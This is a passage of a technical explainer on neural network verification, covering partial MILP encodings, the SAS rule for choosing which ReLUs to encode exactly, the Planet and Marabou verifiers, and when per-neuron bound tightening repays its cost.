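In the example where both weights are −1, suppose the LP solution has ReLU i's input at 0 and its output at 1/2. Then δ is −1/2, and neuron j would rise by 1/2. SAS gives 1/2 if neuron j was at 0 or above, and 0 if it was at −1/2 or below. The global score is 1/4 in both cases.

For a lower bound, the verifier minimizes the target with a second LP and applies the same formulas with the signs of the target's weights reversed. The partial MILPs for a neuron's upper and lower bounds can therefore encode different ReLUs exactly.

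### Why the score does not underestimate the gain

Let T be the LP's maximum and Tᵢ the maximum when only ReLU i is encoded exactly. The gain from encoding ReLU i exactly is T − Tᵢ, which is never negative.

To limit the gain from above, Liao and colleagues construct a point that the program with ReLU i opened must still allow. They start from the LP solution, replace r̄ᵢ by the true output max(0, z̄ᵢ), and carry the change forward to the target with the formulas above. They leave all other values as they were. ReLU i is now exact, and the other ReLUs still lie in their triangles. At this point the target's value is T − SASᵢ. Since Tᵢ is the largest value over all allowed points, it must be at least as large:

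Tᵢ ≥ T − SASᵢ, and so 0 ≤ T − Tᵢ ≤ SASᵢ.

So if a ReLU's score is 0, opening it alone is guaranteed to leave the bound unchanged. A global score of 0 doesn't guarantee this, as the example with two negative weights shows.

The proof is complete for a ReLU in the layer just before the target, because only that ReLU's output and the target change. For a ReLU two layers before the target, the values in the layer between also change, and the constructed point is valid only if they stay within their recorded bounds, a condition the proof leaves unverified. Interval bounds always contain the changed values, but tighter bounds from earlier partial MILPs might exclude them, and the true gain could then exceed the score.

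### The rules applied to one neuron

The earlier example has the target b = 2r₁ + r₂ − 4.5, with a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ both between −2 and 2. The LP's upper bound on b is 0.5 and the exact one is −0.5. If the verifier may open only one ReLU, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Score of r₁ | Score of r₂ | ReLU opened | Upper bound on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times width | 8 | 4 | r₁ | 0.5 |
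| Global score | 2 | 1 | r₁ | 0.5 |
| SAS | 0 | 1 | r₂ | −0.5 |

Both ranges have a width of 4, so the weight-times-width scores are 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 4 = 4. The largest triangle error is 1 for both ReLUs, so their global scores equal their weights. Both rules rank r₁ first because of its larger weight, but encoding it exactly leaves the bound at 0.5.

The LP reaches its maximum at x₁ = x₂ = 1. There a₁ is 2 and r₁ is also 2, its true value, so SAS gives r₁ a score of 2 × (2 − 2) = 0. But a₂ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so r₂ gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Encoding r₂ exactly lowers the bound by its score of 1, to the full MILP's value of −0.5. RefineZono's rule would also reach −0.5, but with two binary variables instead of one, because it encodes every ReLU in this part of the network exactly.

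For the lower bound on b, both SAS scores are 0, so the verifier can keep the LP's bound and skip the MILP.

SAS can mislead if the network's target is changed to r₁ + r₂. The LP's upper bound is then 3, reached at x₁ = 1 for every allowed x₂. If the solver returns x₂ = 1, the scores are 0 for r₁ and 1 for r₂. If it returns x₂ = −1, the scores are swapped. Yet encoding only one of the ReLUs exactly leaves the bound at 3, whichever one is chosen, because the other's triangle relaxation still allows that value at one end of x₂'s range. Encoding both exactly lowers the bound to 2, the true maximum.

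The scores can therefore depend on which of several optimal solutions the LP solver returns. A ReLU with a score of 0 can also still matter once the program has opened another. Liao and colleagues write that a small score makes a ReLU unnecessary, but their proof covers only opening that ReLU by itself.

Choosing ReLUs is easier in branch and bound, because the verifier can compute new scores after every split. For a partial MILP, it has to choose all K before Gurobi starts.

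### Tests on a convolutional network

Liao and colleagues compared the rules on CNN-B-Adv, their convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, which classifies CIFAR-10 images. For image 85 of the dataset, they bounded the neurons in the fourth layer, which is the output layer. With each rule, they encoded 0 to 30 ReLUs exactly in each program and measured the average distance between the bounds l and u.

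With 4 opened ReLUs, SAS matched the bounds that weight times width reached with 24, which reduces the worst case from about 17 million LPs to 16. With 10, it matched the bounds that the global score reached with 22, which reduces the worst case from about 4 million LPs to 1,024. Choosing ReLUs at random gave the worst results.

SAS reduces running time by less than one would expect from these numbers, because many of the ReLUs that the global score selects are irrelevant to the bound and don't slow Gurobi down much either. SAS was still faster than the global score at every level of accuracy, and its running time was easier to predict. On the same image, SAS encoded 14 ReLUs exactly per output and the global score 30, and the bounds were almost equally good on average. With the global score, running times ranged from 47 to 113 seconds across outputs, about twice the variation with SAS, because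 the number of irrelevant ReLUs among the 30 varied.

The factor of six over weight times width is hard to interpret because the version that Liao and colleagues tested can exactly encode only ReLUs in the layer just before the target, while the other rules can also choose from earlier layers. They say this restriction is why that version's bounds stop improving. Huang and colleagues' own method refines neurons in several layers, so the experiment does not show how SAS compares with it.

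Most of these measurements also come from image 85. Liao and colleagues state that the pattern is similar for each neuron in the layer and for other images, but they show the comparison for only one other image, number 37, where the global score needed about three times as many opened ReLUs as SAS. The ranking of the rules may well hold generally, but the factors of two and six are not averages over a set of images.

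### Opening fewer ReLUs or stopping a full MILP early

A verifier could avoid the selection problem by encoding every unstable ReLU exactly and recording the dual bound when time runs out. Liao and colleagues tested this on the same image, using the output neuron that was furthest from verification. The full and partial MILPs used the same hidden-layer bounds, so only the program for the output neuron differed. They gave the full MILP time limits between 100 and 2,000 seconds. Partial MILPs with SAS reached better bounds more than ten times faster, and those with the global score also beat the full MILP at every time limit.

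The result was the same on the much smaller MNIST 5×100 network. Partial MILPs with six opened ReLUs reduced the average distance between l and u to 2.80 in 21 seconds, while full MILPs took 407 seconds to reach that value. With eight opened ReLUs, the distance fell to 2.69 in 27 seconds. Full MILPs had only reached 2.74 after 606 seconds.

With unlimited time, the full MILP would give the tightest bounds. Within a realistic time limit, it has too many binary variables to branch on, and most of them tighten the bound only slightly.

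### The best selection is not the best branching order

After the selection, Gurobi branches on the opened ReLUs in an order that, by default, it adapts to each branch. Liao and colleagues replaced this with a fixed order based on either the SAS scores or the global scores. They used SAS to select the opened ReLUs in every case.

With 45 opened ReLUs on image 85, all three orders gave the same bound. Gurobi's own order took 252 seconds, the global order 251 and the SAS order 448. With 60 opened ReLUs, the times were 306, 281 and 971 seconds respectively, and the SAS order also gave a worse bound than the global one.

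Liao and colleagues note that, perhaps surprisingly, the best rule for selecting ReLUs to encode exactly is not the best for branching on them. Their explanation is that the SAS scores come from a single LP solution, computed before any branching. Once Gurobi has fixed a few ReLUs, the optimum moves to a different point, where other triangles cause the remaining error. The global scores are less accurate at any one point, but they don't depend on a particular solution, so they remain useful in every branch.

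The global order has only about an 8% advantage over Gurobi's default with 60 opened ReLUs, and these runs again cover only one image. A verifier can therefore leave the order to Gurobi with little loss, but imposing the SAS order could more than triple the running time.

### Deciding how many to open

The scores can also help set K. In fully connected networks, Liao and colleagues open up to three more ReLUs than each layer's minimum, but only if the additional ReLUs have SAS scores above 0.01.

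For the outputs of CNN-B-Adv they use the incumbent instead. The program minimizes a safety margin, which must stay above zero for every allowed input. A negative incumbent is a feasible point with a negative margin, so the program cannot prove the property however long Gurobi runs. They therefore start with at least 45 opened ReLUs and open more, up to 300, until the incumbent is about +0.1. Gurobi then has to raise the dual bound above zero, and the 0.1 leaves some room to do this without solving to optimality.

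Some queries need far more binary variables than is typical. On image 76, the average program for CNN-B-Adv took one second, but one output needed about 200 ReLUs encoded exactly and took 609 seconds.

Another approach is to start with few opened ReLUs and open more whenever the proof fails. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2023) do this only for the output neurons in *Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*. According to Liao and colleagues, the approach works only for networks up to about 500 neurons. Without tight bounds on the hidden neurons, the program for an output ends up with many opened ReLUs. The rounds must also run one after another, whereas the programs for a hidden layer can all run in parallel.

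## How do SMT-based verifiers run these programs during the search?

An SMT-based verifier can solve its neuron-bound programs just once, before the first case split, or solve them again after later splits. Each split adds constraints, so solving again can give tighter bounds. But a search may create tens of thousands of subqueries, and each would need its own set of programs. Planet, Ehlers's verifier from 2017, solves the programs only before the search. Marabou runs a fast symbolic analysis throughout the search and offers LPs and MILPs as options.

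### Planet: neuron LPs first, then one LP per branch

Ehlers built Planet from the SAT solver MiniSat and the open-source LP solver GLPK. A SAT solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. Planet gives MiniSat two variables for every ReLU, one per phase, and clauses that make exactly one of them true. These clauses don't contain the network's weights, so the LP solver checks whether any input could produce the phases MiniSat assigns.

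Planet solves LPs to tighten every node's bounds before the search, and includes the property in the constraints. It repeats this until the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total. For very large networks, it stops after 5,000 updates if every node has been updated at least three times.

Planet solves no further programs for individual neurons during the search. It keeps using the root bounds as coefficients of the triangle relaxations, and also uses them to infer phases by simple arithmetic. In an example from Ehlers, two ReLUs feed a node that outputs the larger of their values, and this output must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If MiniSat makes one ReLU inactive, the other must be active, because otherwise the node would output 0. Such inferences take time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving an LP takes.

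The search repeats these steps:

1. MiniSat derives every phase that follows from its clauses and the phases chosen so far.
2. Planet propagates bounds through the network and adds any phases they imply.
3. When neither step gives anything new, GLPK checks whether the relaxed network has a solution with these phases.
4. If there is no solution, Planet adds a clause that rules out this combination of phases, and MiniSat backtracks. If there is one, MiniSat chooses another phase.

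If the LP still has a solution when every phase is fixed, the relaxation has become exact, and the solution is a counterexample.

Often only a few of the chosen phases cause a conflict. Planet finds a small conflicting set by elastic filtering. It lets the LP violate the phase constraints and minimizes the total violation. It then makes the constraints with the largest violation strict again and repeats the process until the LP has no solution. The strict constraints now contradict each other, so the new clause needs only their phases. With ten unstable ReLUs, a clause with three phases excludes 128 of the 1,024 combinations, while a clause with all ten excludes one.

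When the LP has a solution, that solution minimizes the total output of the ReLUs whose phases are open. If the minimum is above zero, these ReLUs cannot all be inactive, so Planet adds a clause requiring at least one of them to be active. Planet also records which ReLUs already have their exact outputs in the solution. If MiniSat later chooses the same phases for them, Planet can skip the LP.

Ehlers compared solvers on 500 queries about a small collision-avoidance network with 21 ReLUs and a layer of nodes that each output the largest of four values. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow for practical use on the plain encoding. He then added Planet's linear constraints to the encoding and counted the time to compute them in the solvers' runtimes. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi became slightly faster on most queries. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from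 the relaxation it built before the search, which other solvers could use too. The test doesn't separate the benefit of tightening the bounds by LP from that of the triangles.

Planet uses MiniSat's general rules to choose the next phase. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* notes that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which splits matter most. Planet also does not search for a feasible point that could end the run early. Tight bounds at the root therefore limit the number of possible splits but do not help Planet choose among them.

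### What a split does to the programs

When the verifier splits on a ReLU, it replaces that ReLU's triangle relaxation with the linear constraints of one phase or, in a MILP, fixes its binary variable. Every program solved below that split can include the new constraints, but the resulting bounds then hold only in that part of the search tree.

A subquery can safely inherit all the bounds of the query above it, but not those of a neighbouring branch. In the earlier example with the neuron c = 2r₁ + r₂ − 3, two rounds of LPs showed that a₁ ≥ 0 in the branch where c is active, which fixes the ReLU of a₁ as active. In the other branch, the input x₁ = x₂ = −1 gives a₁ = −2. If the verifier kept the bound a₁ ≥ 0 after backtracking, it would exclude this input and many others, and could report UNSAT for a query that has a counterexample.

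A verifier that learns clauses can reuse some of what it finds in one branch. If it finds that c is inactive whenever the first ReLU is inactive, it can learn the clause "either c is inactive or the first ReLU is active". This clause holds in both branches, so the verifier can keep it after leaving the branch where it found it. A ReLU fixed after ten splits gives a clause with up to eleven conditions, which will rarely rule anything out elsewhere. When Planet ran out of time after four hours on a digit classifier query, Ehlers saw long conflict clauses and took them as a sign that the query was hard.

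The chosen phases can also contradict each other. If c is active and the first ReLU is inactive, r₁ is 0 and r₂ must be at least 3, but r₂ is at most 2. The LP has no solution, so the verifier closes the branch. It doesn't need to run the programs for the other neurons, because an LP that includes all the constraints has no solution whatever its objective.

A program that covers the network only up to the neuron it bounds may miss such a contradiction. The program for a₁ usually leaves out c, so in this branch it would return bounds of −2 and 0 even though no input satisfies the branch's constraints. A verifier that uses these shorter programs must therefore check the whole subquery separately.

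### How Marabou turns a query into neuron bounds

Marabou accepts a verification query as a set of linear and nonlinear constraints. In version 2.0, described by Wu and colleagues, a preprocessor first simplifies the constraints and repeatedly propagates bounds through them. When the bounds fix a ReLU, the preprocessor replaces it with a linear constraint. It also merges variables that are always equal and removes constant ones.

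To speed up splitting, the preprocessor adds a variable for each remaining ReLU. For r = max(0, z), the variable is s = r − z, which is never negative. The active case is then s ≤ 0 and the inactive case is r ≤ 0. Both only change the bound of an existing variable, so Marabou's own LP solver keeps the same equations throughout the search. Avoiding new equations cut that solver's running time by more than half. It also saved memory, because Marabou no longer has to store a full copy of the equations at each split.

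Bounding neurons layer by layer requires the network's structure, which isn't explicit in a list of constraints. Marabou's network-level reasoner reconstructs this structure as a graph of layers, with their weights, the layers that feed them, and a record of which variable represents which neuron. The reconstruction also works for queries that users write constraint by constraint. In one such query, about a neural network called Decima that schedules jobs on computing clusters, the reasoner found layers with connections that skip over other layers. If the reconstruction fails, Marabou has no network-level reasoner for that query and can't run the layer-by-layer analyses.

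The reasoner offers seven analyses. Interval propagation, symbolic bound propagation and DeepPoly/CROWN do not call an LP solver, and DeepPoly/CROWN is the default. The other four do:

- LP-based tightening replaces the unstable ReLUs with their relaxations and bounds neurons by LP.
- MILP-based tightening can keep ReLUs exact, at the price of binary variables.
- Forward-backward analysis also carries information from later constraints back to earlier neurons, as in the branch where c was active. Wu and colleagues credit it to the work on Decima.
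- Iterative propagation tests whether a ReLU can be in a given phase at all.

An encoder translates the current constraints into a program for Gurobi. It can encode a ReLU exactly or by its relaxation, but it can encode smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid only by their relaxations. Even a full MILP would therefore be approximate for a network that contains smooth activations.

Wu and colleagues state that the network-level reasoner runs whenever the search reaches a new combination of splits. It starts from the latest bounds and immediately returns any tighter ones to the search. They do not describe a separate schedule for the analyses that call a solver. All of the reasoner's analyses except interval propagation can run in parallel.

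Running a full set of LPs at every state would take a lot of computation even for a small network. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits for each of the ACAS Xu networks on which it proved one property. Each split creates two new states, and a network with 300 unstable ReLUs needs 600 programs per state, or about 44 million in total. At one millisecond each, they would take more than 12 hours. The real number would be lower, because splits fix many of the ReLUs and tighter bounds shorten the search, but the estimate helps explain why verifiers run a symbolic analysis at each state by default. A verifier can also run LPs or MILPs at the root, and the resulting bounds remain valid in every subquery.

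### What the search does with the bounds

Marabou records which bounds belong to which search state. When it splits, it opens a new level for variable bounds and ReLU phases, and when it backtracks, it restores the values of the earlier level, so bounds from one branch don't affect another. In 2024 Wu and colleagues described this record as a step towards learning clauses from conflicts. Planet had learned clauses this way in 2017, but Marabou did not yet fully support it.

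By default, Marabou looks for a counterexample at each state using a procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI starts with a solution of the relaxed constraints and adds up how far each ReLU's output is from its true value. In the first example, the LP solution for b had a₂ = 0 and r₂ = 1, so the second ReLU contributes an error of 1. DeepSoI then searches, partly at random, for a solution with a smaller total error. If the total is zero, the network can produce that solution, so it is a counterexample.

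Tighter neuron bounds shrink the relaxations, which removes some of the false solutions from this search. Marabou also uses DeepSoI to choose which ReLU to split on, based on an estimate of how strongly each one affects the total error. The bounds can therefore change both the number and order of splits, and a comparison of running times includes both effects.

Marabou can use Gurobi instead of its own solver for the LPs in its search, and its README recommends building with Gurobi for the best speed. Tightening neuron bounds by LP is a separate option that also needs Gurobi. Marabou's Python documentation lists no setting for this option, though the *Marabou Tutorial* calls that documentation outdated.

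Shmuel and Katz added another analysis, which uses branching heuristics to select a few neurons and derives linear constraints linking them. It solved 49% more of their test queries than base Marabou.

### Dividing the search among threads

Marabou runs on a single thread by default, but it has two multithreaded modes. In portfolio mode, every thread works on the same query with a different random seed, so DeepSoI follows different paths. The README recommends this mode for fewer than about 30 threads. In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides the query into subqueries and gives them to idle threads. If a subquery times out, Marabou divides it again and gives the parts a longer time limit.

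Marabou can form these subqueries by splitting ReLUs or by halving an input's range. An input split relies on bound propagation to turn the narrower input range into tighter neuron bounds, rather than fixing any ReLU directly. This works best when there are few inputs.

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) compares splitting inputs with splitting ReLUs, using eight processor cores and one hour per query. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, splitting inputs proved 130 queries UNSAT and splitting ReLUs proved 125. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, splitting inputs proved 78 and splitting ReLUs proved 181. Splitting inputs did worse there than no parallel splitting, with which Marabou proved 140 queries on a single core. Halving the range of one pixel gives the verifier two queries to solve but hardly tightens the neuron bounds,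 since the other 783 pixels keep their full ranges. By default, Marabou 2.0 splits inputs only when there are ten or fewer.

### Iterative propagation

The same 2020 paper introduced iterative propagation, a way to fix the phases of ReLUs before the search without computing numerical bounds. For each unstable ReLU, Marabou assumes one phase and runs its solver on the whole query for a short time. If the result is UNSAT, no counterexample has the ReLU in that phase, so Marabou fixes it in the other one. If the solver runs out of time, the ReLU stays unstable. Marabou repeats the pass over the remaining ReLUs until a pass fixes none.

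Suppose c is now the network's output and any value of 0 or more is unsafe. If Marabou assumes that the first ReLU is inactive, r₁ is 0 and r₂ would have to be at least 3. This is impossible, so the ReLU must be active. An LP that minimizes a₁ under the same property gives a lower bound of only −2/3 in the first round. Assuming a phase removes the triangle for this ReLU, but the LP keeps it, which allows r₁ to be positive when a₁ is negative.

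The solver may also split on other ReLUs during the test, so it can find contradictions that an LP would miss. But the test determines only the neuron's phase, in this case that a₁ is at least 0 for any counterexample. A MILP would give a lower bound of 1, which would make later relaxations tighter. The fixed phases apply only to this property because each test includes the unsafe outputs.

Marabou tests the phase with the narrower range. If a neuron lies between −0.5 and 4.5, it assumes that the ReLU is inactive, because that phase leaves less room for a counterexample and the solver may rule it out quickly. Wu and colleagues measure how unbalanced the two phases are by the ReLU's polarity, (u + l)/(u − l), which is 0.8 here. A polarity near 1 or −1 means that one phase is much narrower than the other. Splitting such a ReLU during the search is often a poor choice, because one subquery is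 easy but the other is almost as hard as the original. Marabou therefore gives priority to ReLUs with a polarity near zero, chosen from the earliest 5% of those still unstable. Iterative propagation is meant to remove the unbalanced ones before the search.

The tests can run in parallel. A test that starts before another has finished can't use the other's result, which makes it weaker but still correct. With the paper's two-second limit, one pass over an ACAS Xu network with 300 unstable ReLUs takes at most ten minutes on one core, or about 75 seconds on eight.

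Wu and colleagues measured the effect on 680 queries about ACAS Xu networks, digit classifiers and networks that estimate an aircraft's position from a camera image. They combined iterative propagation with a direction heuristic, which explores the wider phase of a ReLU first in the hope of finding a counterexample sooner:

| Configuration | SAT queries solved | UNSAT queries solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
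| Split-and-conquer | 101 | 458 | 559 |
| With iterative propagation | 99 | 463 | 562 |
| With the direction heuristic | 105 | 461 | 566 |
| With both | 109 | 465 | 574 |

Adding iterative propagation alone solved three more queries, and adding it to the direction heuristic solved eight more, a gain of about 1% at most. Neither addition solved any more ACAS Xu queries. The version with both techniques was slower on easy queries and moved ahead only after about 500 seconds, as one would expect of a method that does much of its work before the search.

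A smaller experiment with 120 queries and 32 cores varied the time limit per ReLU. Longer limits fixed more ReLUs and left less work for the search, but above eight seconds the extra preprocessing time offset the savings.

These 2020 results show that iterative propagation can be worth the time it takes, but the gains may be different in the current Marabou. In 2020, Marabou ran symbolic bound propagation only on networks with at most ten inputs. This excluded the image networks, where all the additional solved queries came from. Marabou now runs DeepPoly by default, which might already fix some of the ReLUs that iterative propagation fixed in 2020. But a faster solver can also complete more tests within the same time limit.

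### Handing the whole query to Gurobi

Marabou's --milp mode leaves the search to Gurobi, whereas per-neuron tightening uses Gurobi only to compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In --milp mode, Marabou runs its preprocessor and network-level analyses, then encodes the whole network and the unsafe outputs as a single MILP. Gurobi chooses and closes the branches as it determines whether the MILP has a solution.

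Tight neuron bounds still help Gurobi, but Marabou no longer uses its own search, with its repeated symbolic analysis and DeepSoI, after it passes the program to Gurobi. If the network contains activation functions that the encoder can only relax, Gurobi may return a solution that the network cannot produce.

The mode is off by default and requires Gurobi. Ehlers's 2017 experiment is early evidence for this division of labour, since Gurobi outperformed Planet once given the constraints Planet had computed. But his network had only 21 ReLUs, and a larger one leaves many more binary variables after tightening.

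## When does a smaller search tree repay the cost?

Per-neuron tightening saves time on a query if

time for tightening + time to search the new tree < time to search the old tree.

Whether tightening saves time can depend heavily on where in the search the verifier does it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the search without tightening visits 4,000 nodes at 0.5 seconds each, so the query takes 2,000 seconds. Bounding every neuron once at the root takes 125 seconds, which leaves time for 3,750 nodes, so the root pass saves time if it shrinks the tree by more than 6.25%. If the verifier runs the same pass at every node, each node takes 125.5 seconds, and tightening saves time only if the tree has at most 15 nodes.

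A verifier could also repeat the pass only near the top of the tree. Suppose the root pass leaves 3,000 nodes and each split divides them evenly, so each half has 1,500 nodes after the first split. A pass takes as long as searching 250 nodes, so it has to remove a sixth of the nodes in a half to make up for its own running time. Two levels further down, each part has 375 nodes and the pass has to remove two thirds of them. One level below that, searching a whole part takes about 94 seconds, which is less than the pass itself takes. In practice, passes get faster further down because splits fix some of the ReLUs, but there is also less search left to save.

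Each ReLU that the root pass fixes also makes the remaining nodes quicker to process, which a count of nodes doesn't measure. If the time per node fell from 0.5 to 0.45 seconds, the pass would save time even if the search still processed all 4,000 nodes, because 125 seconds for the pass plus 1,800 for the nodes is less than the original 2,000.

### Deciding without knowing the size of the tree

The search time without tightening is unknown before the search starts. A simple rule is to search with the existing bounds for about as long as a tightening pass would take, and to tighten only if the query is still unresolved.

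In an invented set of 100 queries, 90 need 5 seconds of search and 10 need 2,000, for a total of 20,450 seconds. Suppose a 125-second tightening pass halves the search time of the hard queries and does nothing for the easy ones. Tightening every query then raises the total to 22,950 seconds, even though it halves the hard searches. If the verifier instead searches for 125 seconds first and tightens only the ten queries that remain, the total falls to 12,950 seconds. Hybrid MILP, the verifier that Liao and colleagues built around their partial MILPs, works in this order and leaves the easy queries to a fast verifier.

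Tightening also takes less time per query when several queries can share the bounds. A robustness query about an image with ten possible classes often consists of nine smaller queries, one for each wrong class, all with the same allowed inputs. If the LPs or MILPs don't include the unsafe-output constraint, one tightening pass serves all nine. A 125-second pass then adds about 14 seconds per query, which it makes up by removing 28 nodes from each tree.

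Most published measurements come from MILP-based verifiers, which use Gurobi for the search. These measurements don't apply directly to SMT-based verifiers, which run their own bound analysis as they search.

### MILP solvers: images that need almost no search

Tjeng and colleagues timed the two sides of the condition separately on their digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. They removed one feature of their verifier at a time and recorded the averages per image:

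| Version | Computing bounds | Final MILP | Nodes explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| LPs from the start, without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds that hold for every image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 |
| One constant M in place of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

The standard version spends 98% of its time computing bounds, which leave Gurobi almost nothing to search. For more than 95% of the images, Gurobi explored no nodes. Further tightening would be wasted here because it could save at most 0.08 seconds per image.

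The third row is the clearest example of tightening that saves time overall. Computing new bounds for the neighbourhood of each image takes about 2 seconds longer than starting from bounds that hold for every image, but it saves 56 seconds in the final MILP. The 1.49 seconds exclude the 3,593 seconds spent computing the reusable bounds, which adds only 0.36 seconds per image when spread over the 10,000 images of the test set. So the reusable bounds are slower overall because they are loose, and sharing them among more images would not change that.

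The last row shows that the time for tightening isn't a fixed price, because it depends on the coefficients in the encoding.

All four versions use LPs, so the experiment doesn't measure what LP tightening adds to interval arithmetic. Some of the images that needed no search might not have needed the LPs either.

Search time also varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. On a second classifier with the same architecture but different training, the median image again needed no nodes. The average was about 750 because one image in twenty needed more than 3,500. Those few images account for almost all of the search time that better bounds could still save.

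### MILP solvers: from intervals to LPs to MILPs as networks grow

Grimstad and Andersson do include a baseline without LPs. Their problems come from process optimization, where a trained network replaces a complicated function. In one set of tests, Gurobi minimized the output of one ReLU network under the constraint that a second network with the same inputs had to output a given value. Both networks took n inputs between −1 and 1, and their size grew with n.

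They compared interval arithmetic with LPs and with two kinds of MILP, each limited to one second per bound. The smaller MILP stops at the neuron it bounds, while the larger one includes the whole network and its output constraint. The table gives the average total time over five problems, including the time for tightening. The limit was 600 seconds, and the brackets show how many problems Gurobi solved where it didn't solve all five:

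| n | ReLUs in both networks | Intervals | LP | Smaller MILP | Larger MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 4.0 s | 37 s |
| 4 | 140 | 3.6 s | 2.1 s | 8.9 s | 85 s |
| 5 | 220 | 204 s (4) | 140 s (4) | 109 s | 320 s |
| 6 | 320 | 433 s (2) | 301 s (3) | 274 s | 542 s (3) |

Intervals were fastest overall for n = 3, LPs for n = 4 and the smaller MILPs for the two largest sizes. The larger MILPs were never fastest. For n = 4, the LPs took 0.4 seconds and shortened the subsequent optimization from 3.5 seconds to 1.6. The smaller MILPs shortened it further, to 1.2 seconds, but took 7.7 seconds themselves. The whole problem took only 3.6 seconds with intervals, so no reduction in optimization time could have made the smaller MILPs faster overall.

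For n = 6, tightening the bounds with the smaller MILPs took 196 seconds. It reduced the average optimization time from 433 seconds to 78 and was the only method with which Gurobi solved all five problems. The larger MILPs took 473 seconds, which left too little of the 600-second limit for the optimization. Without that limit, the averages for intervals and LPs would be higher, so the gap between them and the smaller MILPs is larger than the table shows. Each row covers only five problems, so the sizes at which one method becomes faster than another are approximate.

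Plate and colleagues exclude MILP tightening from their study, arguing that it quickly takes more time than it saves. They cite Grimstad and Andersson, among others, on the technique, but that paper's results support their judgement only for the smaller networks.

### MILP solvers: paying once and solving many times

Grimstad and Andersson also tested a practical case, an offshore oil field whose production they wanted to maximize. Ten ReLU networks modelled its eight wells and two risers, the pipes that carry the oil up to the platform. They trained a shallow and a deep version of these networks with the same number of ReLUs. Gurobi had one hour for the optimization, and the time for tightening came on top:

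| Method | Shallow: tightening | Shallow: optimization | Deep: tightening | Deep: optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3 s | unfinished | 0.3 s | no solution found |
| LP | 1.6 s | unfinished | 2.5 s | no solution found |
| Smaller MILP, 60 s per bound | 19 s | 2,383 s | 220 s | no solution found |
| Larger MILP, 60 s per bound | 613 s | 20 s | 3,543 s | 57 s |
| Larger MILP, no limit | 613 s | 20 s | 10,161 s | 5 s |

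For the shallow networks, after ten minutes of tightening with MILPs, Gurobi took 20 seconds to solve a problem that it otherwise couldn't finish in an hour. Tightening with LPs helped much less. After an hour, the gap between the incumbent and the dual bound was 4.7% with LP bounds and 7.5% with interval bounds.

The larger MILPs did well here because the problem fixes the pressure at the top of each riser, which is the output of a network. The bounds on earlier neurons therefore only have to cover inputs that produce this pressure. A verifier can tighten its bounds in the same way if it restricts its programs to unsafe outputs, but LPs may benefit much less than MILPs. When Grimstad and Andersson narrowed the allowed output of ten small random networks from [−1, 1] to exactly zero, the average distance between l and u fell by 24% with the larger MILPs and by 1.4% with LPs.

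For the deep networks, removing the 60-second limit adds 6,618 seconds of tightening and saves 52 seconds of optimization, so it isn't worthwhile for a single problem. It saves time overall if the operator solves at least 128 variants of the problem with the same bounds. This is realistic for an operator who adjusts an oil field's plan every day, provided the changes don't invalidate the bounds.

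Reusing the bounds is more promising here than it was for Tjeng and colleagues' images, because each new problem can span the full input range for which the bounds were computed.

An exception to this trend involves a third kind of MILP, which encodes the layers up to the neuron exactly and keeps the later ones as triangle relaxations. Its bounds should be at least as tight as those of the smaller MILP. On the shallow networks, however, Gurobi finished in 2,383 seconds with the smaller MILP's bounds, while with the third MILP's bounds it still had a gap of 15.5% after an hour, twice as large as with plain intervals. Changing the coefficients also changes the order in which a solver branches and the incumbents it finds, and on a single problem this can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds.

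### How size, regularization and pruning shift the balance

Badilla and colleagues trained 96 digit classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, two kinds of regularization at three strengths each, and four levels of pruning. Regularization penalizes large weights during training, either by their absolute values (L1) or by their squares (L2). Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero after training.

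The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds in most of these networks. The worst case was a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, where an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, so replacing LPs with MILPs tightens the bounds most in the deep layers, where each MILP also has the most binary variables.

Stronger regularization and heavier pruning sped up both LP and MILP tightening, especially MILP. This doesn't necessarily mean that MILP tightening reduces total verification time more often on such networks, because they are also easier to search.

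When Plate and colleagues trained networks with moderate L1 regularization, Gurobi needed only 11% of the time it took on unregularized networks with the same architecture, and it solved 352 of 360 problems instead of 151. Tightening by LP reduced its time to 57%. An engineer who can still retrain the network can therefore save much more time with regularization than with bound tightening, although the strongest regularization in the experiments made the networks noticeably less accurate. Dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, made Gurobi about five times slower.

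Tjeng and colleagues found a similar effect from pruning. In a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, they set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312 seconds to 70, and the share of images for which verification timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The error rate on test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. But pruning produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to verify the original.

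The same classifier is also an example of a network that per-neuron tightening can help only a little. Interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for its only hidden layer, yet about 298 of its 500 ReLUs remained unstable for an average image. An LP or MILP that describes only the network and its inputs could not have stabilized any of them and could have tightened only the bounds on the outputs.

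Badilla and colleagues compared how verification performs with MILP bounds, LP bounds and crude bounds that use a single number for each layer. For each architecture, they ran ten queries on one network, with an hour for each query. Gurobi solved the most queries to optimality with MILP bounds. LP bounds did best overall if a remaining gap of up to 1% also counts as success.

The best choice of bounds depended on the architecture. On the shallower networks, even the crude bounds worked well. On the network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds beat MILP bounds, and on the deepest networks MILP bounds were best. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb and suggest a hybrid that uses crude bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest.

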